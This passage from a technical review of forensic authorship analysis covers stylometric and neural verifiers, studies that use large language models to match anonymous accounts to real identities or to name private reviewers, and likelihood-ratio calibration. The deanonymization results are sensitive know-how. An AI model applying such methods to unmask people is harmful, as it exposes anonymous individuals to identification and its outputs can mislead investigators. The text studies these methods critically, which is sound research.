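| Texts | Test pairs | LambdaG | LUAR, masked texts | LUAR, original texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 2,662 | 70.5% | 58.3% | 81.2% |
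| Film reviews | 1,600 | 79.6% | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| Blogs | 1,800 | 89.1% | 79.2% | 90.2% |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 226 | 87.6% | 76.1% | 88.5% |
| Chat logs | 312 | 95.5% | 89.4% | 95.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 2,400 | 92.1% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| Enron emails | 96 | 90.6% | 75.0% | 71.9% |
| Stack Exchange posts | 228 | 87.3% | 68.0% | 61.4% |

LUAR's lead on the Wikipedia pages is two pairs out of 226, which could easily be chance. Its lead on news articles is about 285 pairs and needs an explanation. Reporters often cover the same field for years, so shared words such as "crude", "barrels" and "OPEC" are a useful clue to authorship, and a network may link two articles that contain them even if different people wrote them. Masking removed that clue, and LUAR's accuracy fell by 23 points. On the Stack Exchange collection, where the forums are a misleading clue to authorship, LUAR did worse with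 the original words than with masked ones. Both results suggest that it was using subject matter.

Masking puts LUAR at a disadvantage, though, because the network was trained on ordinary sentences and only briefly tuned on masked ones. Its true ability to recognise style probably lies between the scores in the two columns. LUAR was also at a disadvantage on the Stack Exchange posts, which average more than 2,000 tokens, because it used at most 512 of them while LambdaG used them all.

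AdHominem's accuracy did not exceed 67.3 per cent on any collection and was close to 50 per cent on several, although Nini and colleagues credit it with first place in the 2020 PAN competition, which used fan fiction. The tuning sets were tiny for such a model, ranging from 64 pairs for the Enron emails to 1,776 for the news articles. Its success with fan fiction evidently did not carry over to emails and hotel reviews without much more data.

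The researchers who ran this comparison also invented LambdaG, so replication by another team would be valuable. They did report the collections where other methods outperformed LambdaG, including Stack Exchange, where a simple classifier built on feature differences did better.

### Newer comparisons

Some recent results favour neural systems. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR, which was trained on Reddit, on blogs. LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 with five posts combined. A baseline that counted words scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. This shows that LUAR can transfer between two kinds of informal online writing, and that a single post is often too little text. But counting all words is a weak baseline because it mostly measures topic, and the study did not include LambdaG.

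Kirby's comparison has a similar gap. The new network scores higher overall than six earlier systems on the 2021 fan fiction, but those systems don't include LambdaG or LUAR, and Kirby leaves other kinds of text to future work.

*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) tested a network trained on texts in many languages, including Greek and Dutch. Without further tuning, it did best overall on PAN verification data against four other embedding networks, among them LUAR. This comparison also left out non-neural methods. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) still presents LUAR as the general framework for moving between kinds of text, and describes newer work that tunes large language models to search for texts by the same author.

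Examiners can combine embeddings with counted features. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) found that doing so improved results on Japanese blogs.

### Explaining a neural result

An examiner who uses LambdaG can show a court which words raised the score, but an embedding provides no comparable explanation. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* points out that the individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning of their own, and that an embedding is meaningful only in relation to other embeddings. An examiner therefore can't say that a particular number measures comma use, for example.

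Some software colours the words that seem to have influenced a network most. According to the same study, the colouring may not reflect what the network did, and a person still has to guess why a passage stands out. If the program highlights "however, I", the reason might be the word, the comma or the position in the sentence.

Researchers learn more by altering the texts and seeing how the scores change, as in the masking experiments. An examiner can do the same in a case by replacing the names and topic words in Q and K and scoring the pair again. A large drop suggests that the network relied on subject matter, although the drop may also come from replacement symbols that were rare in the training data. These tests show what the network is sensitive to, but they do not produce a list of the writer's habits.

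The training data is also hard to examine. With the Impostors method or LambdaG, an expert can hand over every comparison text. The LUAR version that Nini and colleagues tested was trained on comments by Reddit users who had each posted between 100 and 1,000 times from July 2015 to June 2016. Nobody can read 300 million comments to check how many resemble the texts in a case, and the score does not show which comments influenced it. Kirby has published the code and training data for the fan-fiction network, so an opposing expert could at least repeat the training.

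## Asking a large language model who wrote a text

A neural verifier gives the examiner a distance between two texts, whereas a large language model answers in words, often with reasons, and needs no further training for the task. People use it in three ways. An examiner can supply Q and K and ask whether one person wrote both. An investigator can ask which of many accounts belongs to the person behind an anonymous one, judging by the jobs, places and opinions that the posts mention. Or someone can supply Q alone and ask for a name, which the model can produce only from what it retained of its training data. These tasks rely on different evidence, so success at one is a poor guide to success at the others.

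### Comparing two supplied texts

*Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) reports one of the early tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given pairs of blog posts or Enron emails and asked whether the same person wrote both, with varying amounts of guidance in the prompt. GPT-4 did best, and most models improved when the prompt listed features that forensic linguists use, such as punctuation, modal verbs and misspellings. In one example, GPT-4 compared two film reviews by the same person. Without the list, it answered "different authors" because one review was about a horror film and the other about a teen comedy, and it mixed up which was which. With the list, it gave the right answer.

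The test was small, with three runs of 30 pairs for each collection. Even if all 90 pairs were different, an accuracy of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. The researchers also found that the models tended to answer "different authors" whenever the test was not evenly split between the two answers.

Later work casts doubt on the value of the feature list. *Sui Generis* (2024) tested language models on pairs of Latin texts by 22 authors, and guidance based on philological and historical features worsened the results of every model except Gemini. In one setting, GPT-4o was right in 96 per cent of its "same author" answers but found only 43 per cent of the same-author pairs. Given 100 same-author pairs and 100 different-author pairs, it would match 43 correctly and about two falsely. If only one pair in ten shared an author, more than a quarter of its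 "same author" answers would be wrong at the same error rates.

In *GerAV*, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 480 pairs of German texts from Reddit and Twitter. GPT-5 did better when asked the plain question than when told to analyse the style first. A much smaller open model that the researchers trained on labelled German pairs outperformed it by 3 points of accuracy and 0.08 on F1. F1 gives no credit for correct "different author" answers, so the wider gap in F1 suggests that GPT-5's main weakness was missing same-author pairs.

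The same study tested four small open models without training them on the task. The best had an average F1 of 0.66, about what a program would score by always answering "same author". Longer texts helped a great deal. Without training on the task, the open model Gemma 3 scored well below its trained version on the shortest texts but nearly matched it at around 1,000 words.

Prompting also works poorly when the texts differ in genre. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, cite results for a prompted Llama 3 model on English news articles and tweets by the same journalists. Its F1 was 0.77 on pairs of articles and 0.79 on pairs of tweets, but 0.40 when it compared an article with a tweet. A model they trained for the task scored 0.86 on the mixed pairs. An examiner who asks a chatbot to compare a suspect's work reports with an anonymous tweet is therefore relying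 on the kind of cross-genre comparison that the Llama 3 model did worst.

Even a trained model can do worse when the two texts were written years apart. On German reviews, one model's F1 fell from 0.90 for texts less than a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart.

Examiners can also use a model's probabilities instead of its verbal answer. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities a language model assigns to words to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another. This did substantially better at verification than prompting models of similar size. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes a related method by Hu and colleagues, which picked the right author out of ten about 85 per cent of the time on film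 reviews and blogs. Like LambdaG, both methods measure how well one text predicts another, but they use a very large general model instead of small models of each person's grammar.

Users cannot see GPT-5's probabilities, so the researchers who tested it on German could not calculate its AUC. An examiner who receives only "yes" or "no" has no score to calibrate. Using GPT-5 also means sending the evidence to a company's servers, whereas a laboratory can run an open model on its own machines and keep it unchanged for an opposing expert to test.

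All these tests used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so they may understate how well prompting works now.

### Matching accounts by the facts they reveal

Finding a text's author among thousands of candidates is much harder than judging whether two texts share an author. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on texts in ten languages, using the models' embeddings and no prompts. The best model at judging pairs had an AUC of 0.968. When it searched 21,808 candidate texts, it placed one by the right author in its top five only 24.7 per cent of the time, and no model exceeded 25.8 per cent. At an AUC of 0.968, about 3 per cent of pairs by different authors score higher than a pair by the same author, which would put roughly 700 candidates ahead of the right one. Many of the different-author pairs in the pair test probably also differed in language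 or genre, which made them easy to reject.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, searched large pools more successfully by relying mainly on what people disclose about themselves. They found 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tested whether a system of language models could match the profiles to the accounts. For each profile, the system either picked an account or declined to answer.

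The researchers reported recall, the share of people the system matched correctly, at a fixed precision, the share of its matches that were right. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55.2 per cent with 89,000. In a search for 1,000 people in the larger pool, the system would therefore match about 552 correctly and about 61 to the wrong account. At 99 per cent precision, its best recall was 45.1 per cent. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, reached 0.1 per cent.

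Another experiment shows how much the results depend on the facts users disclose. The researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films into two sets, one from the main film forum and one from smaller film forums. The system received the posts only as film reviews, with titles, opinions and dates. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of the users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

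Lermen and colleagues say that content is their primary signal, whereas authorship researchers try to remove it. Their system could also use writing style in some of the experiments. An advantage of relying on content is that an investigator can check it, for example by finding out whether a suspect really worked for a certain firm or moved to a certain city. However, the same fact may be counted twice. If police suspected a nurse from Leeds because the anonymous posts mentioned nursing and Leeds, a match based on those details adds nothing to their case.

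The participants had publicly linked their accounts and may never have cared about anonymity, so they were probably easier to find than most people. The researchers accept that this inflates recall but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people. That is plausible for people who resemble the participants, but in the main experiments the right account was always among the candidates. When the researchers added people who had no matching account, the system had to decline to guess more often to keep precision at 90 per cent, and recall fell to about 9 per cent when only one person in 10,000 had a match.

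Some of these accounts may also have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorization alone would not explain why the system did better when its models reasoned for longer. This argument has weakened since they published it in February 2026, because later experiments found that longer reasoning also helps models recall writers they have only partly memorized.

### Naming an author from memory

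Those experiments come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access or other tools, no list of candidates and no other sample of the author's writing. The main experiments on human authors used 18,677 texts from six sources. The paper also tests whether models can recognise AI-written text.

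The researchers needed texts that no model had seen with the author's name attached, so they used reviews whose authorship was never public and texts published after the models' training data ended. The largest set was 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a programme co-chair of the conference, ran this part himself with the approval of his university's ethics board and did not show the reviews to his co-authors.

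The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person. For research papers, naming any co-author counted as correct.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
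| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories and novel extracts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, performed best on every set. It named the reviewer of more than half of the ICML reviews, while a random guess among the conference's reviewers would be right about once in 3,300 attempts. It also did far better on Reddit than Claude Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in the experiment, did poorly on every set.

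The ICML scoring accepted shortened first names and missing middle names, and with exact matching Fable 5.2's score falls to 50.2 per cent. A detector labelled about half of the published reviews as AI-written, and on the rest Fable 5.2 scored 39.3 per cent. The 398 private reviews came from only six people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, so they show little about reviewers in general. Fable 5.2 did better on longer stories, naming the author of 13.8 per cent of those under 500 words and 43.3 per cent of those over 4,000.

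### Why familiarity decides the result

A language model learns to predict words, including names and usernames. If its training data include hundreds of comments next to one username, it can learn to associate that username with the commenter's subjects and phrasing. When asked who wrote a new comment with the same subjects and phrasing, it is then likely to give that username. It cannot learn this association for a writer whose work is not in its training data.

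The results fit this explanation. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named 2 per cent of commenters who had not been active in the same forum over the previous year, 13 per cent of those with up to 50 posts there and 69 per cent of those with more than 500. Among fiction writers, it named 4 per cent of those without a profile on the book site Goodreads and all of those whose books had more than 10,000 ratings there. Accuracy also differed between forums, at 79 per cent for comments in one on the programming language C++ and 13 per cent in one on anthropology.

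Desai and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so they gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but 76 per cent of those it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a count of recent posts. One model's ratings also predicted another model's success, which suggests that the ratings reflect how much of a person's writing is online and not just a quirk of one model.

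Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on an answer, made the most difference for Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar. Accuracy on these accounts rose from 8 per cent at the lowest setting to 38 per cent at the highest, though there were only 19 of them. Accuracy on very familiar accounts stayed between 88 and 90 per cent. On unfamiliar accounts it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8 per cent.

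Memorization may also have improved results in the tests with supplied texts. The Enron emails and blog posts that Huang and colleagues used had been public since the mid-2000s, so GPT-4's training data may have included both texts of a pair, along with the author's name. A model would not have this advantage when comparing two unpublished letters.

### Content and style

A model can sometimes name the author of a text without recognising anyone's style, because few people work on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 new research papers that a detector had labelled human-written, varying how much they told Opus 5.5 about each one. When they gave it only the topic, or only the title and abstract, they asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem.

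| Information about the paper | Papers for which the model named an author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

These percentages represent 4, 18 and 26 of the 34 papers. Keywords were rarely enough, so the model was not just naming the best-known people in a field. An abstract, which describes a project in detail, was enough in more than half of the cases. The rise from 53 to 76 per cent with the full text could come from style, but the full text also contains more content, including self-citations. The experiment therefore shows that more text helps, but not whether this is because of style or content.

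Self-citation is an obvious clue in peer review, because reviewers often recommend their own papers. Of the 1,559 published reviews, 106 (7 per cent) cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer in 80 per cent of these and 17 per cent of the others. The reviews with self-citations accounted for about a quarter of its correct answers. For the rest, it must have relied on other clues, perhaps a specialist's opinions or phrasing.

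The models' explanations usually mention both style and content. Fable 5.2 correctly named Joyce Carol Oates as the author of a new story in *The New Yorker*, citing its clipped sentences without subjects and its theme of a menacing father. For a review in a scientific journal, it cited the reviewer's description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view on economic growth and happiness, and British spelling. Across a sample of 5,000 ICML reviews, explanations that discussed earlier research tended to accompany correct answers, while those that discussed the review's layout tended to accompany wrong ones. This suggests that identifying these reviewers depended heavily on content. When the researchers had another model reword the texts, accuracy usually fell but stayed well above zero, so wording probably contributes too.

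A forensic linguist who gives an opinion about style has to distinguish between these sources. If a model names a reviewer because the review recommends three of that person's papers, anyone can see and weigh that clue, which has nothing to do with idiolect.

### What a name is worth as evidence

Each model also stated how confident it was. On the recently published texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more in a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were right. It gave a wrong name with at least 80 per cent confidence in only 0.3 per cent of all its answers, compared with 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The same confidence level therefore does not mean the same thing from one model as from another.

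The 87 per cent figure depends on who wrote the texts, and many of the writers in the test had published a lot. If an anonymous threat comes from someone who has never written anything public, any name the model gives will be wrong, however confident it is. An examiner would need to know how often the model confidently names an author for texts by such people before relying on its confidence in a case.

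Repeating the question gives only limited reassurance. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, and its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 per cent. But only 32.6 per cent of the comments received the same name every time, and nearly a quarter of those names were wrong. The model was right in all five runs for 25 per cent of comments, wrong in all five for 63.2 per cent, and changed between right and wrong for the rest. For the most familiar users, it was right in all five runs on 92.7 per cent of comments.

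A list of candidates raises accuracy, but as with any closed list, the true author may be missing from it. On 2,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 scored 55.4 per cent without a list and 76.1 per cent when it had to choose from the conference's 3,672 publicly listed reviewers. Reviewers who had opted out of that list wrote about 16 per cent of the reviews, so the model could only name the wrong person for those.

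The most serious limitation in casework is that the model cannot compare Q with a suspect whose writing was not in its training data. Suppose police suspect a warehouse worker who has never posted anything in public. The model will not name him whether or not he wrote the threat, so the omission is not evidence in his favour. If it names a well-known blogger instead, that does little to clear the worker. The examiner can give the model some of the worker's letters, but that turns the task into a comparison of supplied texts, with the weaknesses already described.

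A correct-looking name for a prolific writer is more useful, but the examiner still has to know how often the model gives that name for texts by other people. A model may give famous names when it does not recognise a style. Similarly, two of the models attributed nearly all AI-written texts to OpenAI or Anthropic. The percentages for whole collections do not show how often any one person is wrongly named. An examiner could measure this by giving the model texts by other writers in the same genre and counting how often it names the suspect.

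A model's stated reasons may also differ from the causes of its answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that verbal explanations do not reveal what happens inside the network. In the newer work, web searches supported 95.9 per cent of 5,414 factual claims in models' explanations of their answers about ICML reviews. But a model could arrive at a name through associations it never mentions and then produce true statements that fit the name.

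In the part of the study on AI-written text, 9.5 per cent of Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than AI writing tools. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the model's verdicts changed no more often than when they ran the same test twice, so the dates were rarely decisive. As with a neural verifier, an examiner can test a stated reason by removing the feature from Q and asking again several times.

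The software an examiner uses to reach the model can also affect the answer. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw a command-line tool include the account holder's email address in its answer about a text the account holder had written. They ran the main experiments through a direct programming interface to keep such information out. Fable 5.2 also refused more often through the command-line tool, giving no answer on 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the interface. An examiner who pastes Q into a personal chat account may be giving the model the kind of background information that Grant's case managers withhold from human analysts.

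## Expressing and testing the strength of the evidence

The methods described so far produce a distance, a share of rounds won, a cosine similarity or a chatbot's "yes". A judge cannot tell from any of these how much weight the result deserves. Forensic scientists therefore convert results to a common scale, the likelihood ratio, and then test on texts with known authors whether the converted figures are right.

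### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable the evidence is under the two competing hypotheses:

LR = P(E | Hp) / P(E | Hd)

E is the evidence, such as the habits an analyst has found in both Q and K. Hp is the prosecution hypothesis, Hd is the defence hypothesis, and the vertical line means "given". The top of the fraction measures similarity, and the bottom measures typicality.

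If the shared habits would appear in half of all texts of this length by the candidate, but in only one in 200 texts by other possible authors, the likelihood ratio (LR) is 0.5 / 0.005, or 100. An LR of 1 favours neither side, and an LR of 0.01 supports the defence as strongly as 100 supports the prosecution. Analysts often use the base-10 logarithm of the LR, which is 2 for an LR of 100, 0 for an LR of 1 and −2 for an LR of 0.01.

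A yes-or-no answer also has an LR if someone has measured how often the tool gives it for same-author and different-author pairs. In the test on Latin texts, GPT-4o answered "same author" for 43 per cent of the same-author pairs and about 2 per cent of the different-author pairs, so that answer had an LR of a little over 20. "Different authors" had an LR of about 0.6, which is such weak evidence that an examiner would be badly wrong to report it as clearing the suspect.

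### Why the expert does not give a probability of authorship

A court wants to know how probable it is that the suspect wrote Q, which depends on the other evidence as well. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, connects the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR

Suppose 1,000 people are equally likely to have written an anonymous letter, and the analysis then gives an LR of 100 for one of them. The odds that this person wrote it rise from 1:999 to 100:999, which is a probability of 100 in 1,099, or about 9 per cent. The probability is still low because there are so many other candidates. If this person's texts always show the habits found in the letter, an LR of 100 means that one in a hundred texts by other people shows them too, so about ten of the other 999 people would fit the letter just as well.

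The "prosecutor's fallacy" is the mistake of reading an LR of 100 as 99 per cent certainty that the suspect is the author. It confuses the probability of the evidence if someone else wrote the letter with the probability that someone else wrote it, given the evidence. If one in a hundred texts by other people shows the habits, it does not follow that there is only a one in a hundred chance that another person wrote this letter. An LR of 100 gives 99 per cent only if the odds were even to begin with, as when just two people could have written the letter and nothing else pointed to either. If door records cut the list from 1,000 people to ten, the same LR gives about 92 per cent.

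The linguist's findings are the same in all these situations, and only the other evidence differs. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) gives two reasons for leaving the final odds to the court. The expert does not know what the judge or jury already believes, and the odds may amount to an opinion on guilt, which is outside the expert's authority. Softening the opinion does not help, because, as Grant remarks, an expert who reports a 90 per cent chance of a match still takes over the jury's role to that extent.

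Reporting only the LR also makes it easier to combine evidence. If the writing has an LR of 100 and an unrelated finding about a phone's location has an LR of 5, their combined LR is 500. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator required the main forensic disciplines to use the LR framework by October 2026.

### Why scores need calibration

A program can produce a number that looks like an LR without being one. LambdaG, which compares how well models of different people's grammar predict Q, adds up the logarithms of many probability ratios, so its score has the form of a logarithmic LR. But Barlow and colleagues report that raw scores between 50 and 100 were common, and that scores reached 3,321.84 for a pair of texts in a collection of news articles. Taken literally, that highest score is an LR with more than 3,300 digits, which no comparison of newspaper articles could justify.

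The scores still rank the pairs sensibly. On Amazon reviews, LambdaG had an AUC of 0.977, and in most collections same-author pairs tended to score above zero and different-author pairs below. The problem is the size of the scores, and Barlow and colleagues think the main cause is repetition, because LambdaG treats each token as new evidence. A writer who has used "is large enough to be" once is likely to use it again, so the second occurrence should count for less, but LambdaG counts it in full. Scores therefore grow too fast as texts get longer.

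Weather forecasts are poorly calibrated if it rains on only 60 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. An authorship method is well calibrated if likelihood ratios of 100 occur a hundred times as often among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs, and likewise for every other value. Calibration adjusts the method's scores to bring them closer to this.

### Logistic-regression calibration

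The standard technique, logistic regression, came into forensic science from speaker recognition. The analyst takes these steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts with known answers, some by the same author and some by different authors, written under conditions like those of the case.
2. Run the authorship method on every pair and record the scores.
3. Have a program fit the line: logarithm of LR = a + b × score.
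4. Put the score for Q and K into the same equation.

The program sets the shift a and the slope b to the values that make the known answers as probable as possible. It gives same-author and different-author pairs equal weight, so the output is an LR that doesn't depend on any assumption about the suspect.

Suppose the program finds a shift of −0.2 and a slope of 0.04 on the base-10 scale. A raw score of 60 becomes 2.2, an LR of about 160, which is fairly strong evidence but not the overwhelming proof it seemed to be. A raw score of 5 becomes 0, an LR of 1, which favors neither hypothesis, although the raw score taken literally would mean an LR of 100,000. A raw score of −20 becomes −1, an LR of 0.1.

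The calibration line keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot make a method better at telling authors apart. It also does not limit the size of the LR. With the same shift and slope, the raw score of 3,321.84 would still give an LR with more than 130 digits. An analyst should be suspicious of any score far outside the range seen in the calibration pairs.

The analyst needs different texts for each job: reference texts to measure how common habits are, calibration pairs to fit the line, and test pairs to check the result. The analyst can make the different-author pairs by matching Q with other people's texts, matching K with other people's texts, or using only texts from outside the case. These methods can produce systematically different LRs, and Barlow and colleagues found little research on which is best for authorship. An opposing expert may reasonably ask for the result from each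 method.

### Measuring a set of likelihood ratios with Cllr

Accuracy is a poor test of LRs because it counts only right and wrong answers and ignores how strong each one was. Forensic scientists use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which gives every test pair a penalty:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A test with four pairs shows how it works:

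| Pair | LR | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same author | 10 | log₂(1 + 1/10) | 0.14 |
| Same author | 2 | log₂(1 + 1/2) | 0.58 |
| Different authors | 0.1 | log₂(1 + 0.1) | 0.14 |
| Different authors | 0.5 | log₂(1 + 0.5) | 0.58 |

All four LRs support the correct hypothesis, and the weaker ones have higher penalties. The average penalty is 0.36 for each kind of pair, so Cllr is 0.36.

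Suppose the method gives the third pair an LR of 1,000 instead of 0.1. The penalty for that pair jumps to 9.97, and Cllr rises to about 2.8. Three of the four answers are still right, but the one confident mistake makes the overall score very poor. A less confident mistake would raise Cllr far less. If the LR for the third pair were 2, Cllr would be 0.72.

A method that gave every pair an LR of 1 would have a Cllr of exactly 1, so a court would on average be better off ignoring a method with a higher Cllr. Nini and colleagues found that raw LambdaG scores had a Cllr above 1 on all twelve of their collections, five of which are in the table.

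| Texts | Cllr of raw scores | Cllr after calibration | Lowest possible Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Chat logs | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Enron emails | 3.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| News articles | 9.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Scientific papers | 18.04 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The last column gives the lowest Cllr that any adjustment could reach on the same test pairs without changing their order. It measures how well the method separates authors, and the gap between it and the calibrated figure is the loss from imperfect calibration. For the news articles, calibration worked almost perfectly, and the result is poor because LambdaG does not separate reporters well. For the scientific papers, a better adjustment would have lowered the Cllr a good deal.

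Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a good Cllr. Because Cllr is an average over many pairs, an examiner who has obtained an LR of 100 should also check how the method performs at that value. A Tippett plot, a standard graph in this field, shows the share of different-author test pairs with LRs at or above any chosen value. If the LRs are correct, values of 100 or more must be at least a hundred times as common among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs, so no more than one different-author pair in a hundred can reach 100. Among 600 different-author pairs, about six at most should do so. Twenty would mean that the method overstates the strength of the evidence at that level.

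### Correcting LambdaG scores without calibration pairs

Suitable calibration pairs are often hard to find, so Barlow and colleagues looked for a way to do without them. Because most LambdaG scores fall on the right side of zero, they reasoned that the scores mainly need shrinking, and proposed two corrections:

- Square-root correction: score / √N
- Hapax correction: score × V₁ / N

N is the number of tokens in Q after content masking, and V₁ is the number of those tokens that occur exactly once (hapax legomena). The more repetitive the text, the smaller V₁ / N becomes and the more the hapax correction shrinks the score.

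Suppose Q has 900 tokens, 45 of which occur only once, and a raw score of 60. The square-root correction gives a log10 LR of 60 / √900 = 2, or an LR of 100. The hapax correction gives a log10 LR of 60 × 45/900 = 3, or an LR of 1,000. Because the choice of correction can change the LR tenfold on the same text, an examiner has to make it before seeing the score.

The researchers compared both corrections with logistic regression on fifteen collections of English texts, including news, emails, tweets and text messages. On three of these they also varied the length of Q and K from 100 to 9,500 tokens. With each collection weighted equally, the hapax correction did better than logistic regression in 45.4 per cent of tests, and the square-root correction did so in 25.2 per cent. In more than half of the tests where the hapax correction did worse, its Cllr was within 5 per cent of logistic regression's.

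Many of the differences were very small. On Amazon reviews, Cllr was 0.31 with the hapax correction and 0.30 with logistic regression. The hapax correction was clearly better on scientific papers (0.78 against 0.89) and worse on news articles (0.86 against 0.81).

Logistic regression sometimes failed on Avocado, a collection of emails from a defunct technology company, producing a Cllr above 1 for some text lengths. The researchers had only 40 calibration pairs for this collection. Logistic regression also had the best results of all, with a Cllr below 0.005 for some combinations of long texts, while the hapax correction never got below 0.05. A laboratory with several hundred good calibration pairs would probably have had fewer failures, so these tests mostly show that the corrections are safer when calibration data are scarce.

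Barlow and colleagues conclude that the hapax correction is more robust with short texts. Their text-message results do not fit this conclusion well. With 100 to 500 tokens, logistic regression beat both corrections in 80 per cent of the tests, and the hapax correction had a Cllr above 1 when K had only about 100 tokens. In such a short text nearly every token is new, so V₁ / N is too high and the score does not shrink enough.

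The saving in data is also smaller than it first appears. The analyst still needs reference texts for LambdaG, and Barlow and colleagues accept that the corrections must be validated for each case, which takes pairs of texts already known to be by the same author or by different authors. They have no mathematical proof of why these two formulas work, and they tested only English. They designed the hapax correction partly for impersonators such as Jamie Starbuck, who imitated his wife's use of semicolons, but none of the fifteen collections consists of impersonations.

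### Combining systems: a study of Japanese blogs

Logistic regression can also merge the scores of several methods into one LR, which forensic scientists call fusion. The formula has a separate weight for each method's score:

logarithm of LR = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ

Multiplying the methods' separate LRs would count overlapping evidence twice. Fusion learns from the calibration pairs how much each method adds to the others.

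Ghatpande and colleagues tried this on posts from Yahoo! Blog by 2,287 Japanese writers. Each writer contributed two posts of about 1,000 characters, and the researchers used different writers for training, calibration and testing. Five systems counted features and two used neural embeddings. One of the counted features is specific to Japanese, in which writers can often choose among several scripts for a word.

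| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Word-based embeddings | 0.388 |
| Pairs of characters | 0.471 |
| Character-based embeddings | 0.540 |
| Pairs of parts of speech | 0.542 |
| Function words | 0.630 |
| Commas with the character before them | 0.814 |
| Types of script | 0.841 |
| Best fusion of counted features only | 0.440 |
| Fusion of both embeddings | 0.362 |
| Fusion of character pairs and word-based embeddings | 0.346 |
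| Best fusion overall (five systems) | 0.325 |
| Fusion of all seven systems | 0.329 |

The best fusion combined both kinds of embedding with character pairs, commas and types of script. Commas and script were the two weakest systems on their own, but they apparently added information that the others missed, whereas function words and parts of speech did not. The researchers picked this fusion from 120 combinations by its test results, so its tiny lead over the others means little. The gain from adding counted features to embeddings is more convincing, since it appears in every size of fusion.

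Fusion also made the worst errors less serious. With counted features alone, the system gave one pair of texts by the same writer an LR of about 32,000 to 1 in favour of different writers. With the best fusion, the worst such error was about 250 to 1, and the highest LR the system gave to a pair by different writers was about 65.

In the other direction, the fused system gave one same-author pair an LR of about 10²⁸, which the researchers call implausibly large, beyond typical values for DNA. That number is indefensible even for a correct answer, because the chance that someone else had posted from the blogger's account, for instance, must be far higher than one in 10²⁸. The blogger put commas almost everywhere, and the researchers suspect that the counted features inflated the LR, though they have not found the exact cause. One habit may have been counted again and again, as in LambdaG.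 Embeddings are less prone to this because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

Cosine similarity does not measure typicality, so two posts in the most ordinary blogging style can score as high as two posts that share a rare one, although the rare match is much stronger evidence. Ghatpande and colleagues used it because methods that also measure typicality need more than two posts per writer. All their posts came from one website and a single year. They expect performance to be worse when the texts are mismatched, such as an email and a social media post.

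### Validation under the conditions of the case

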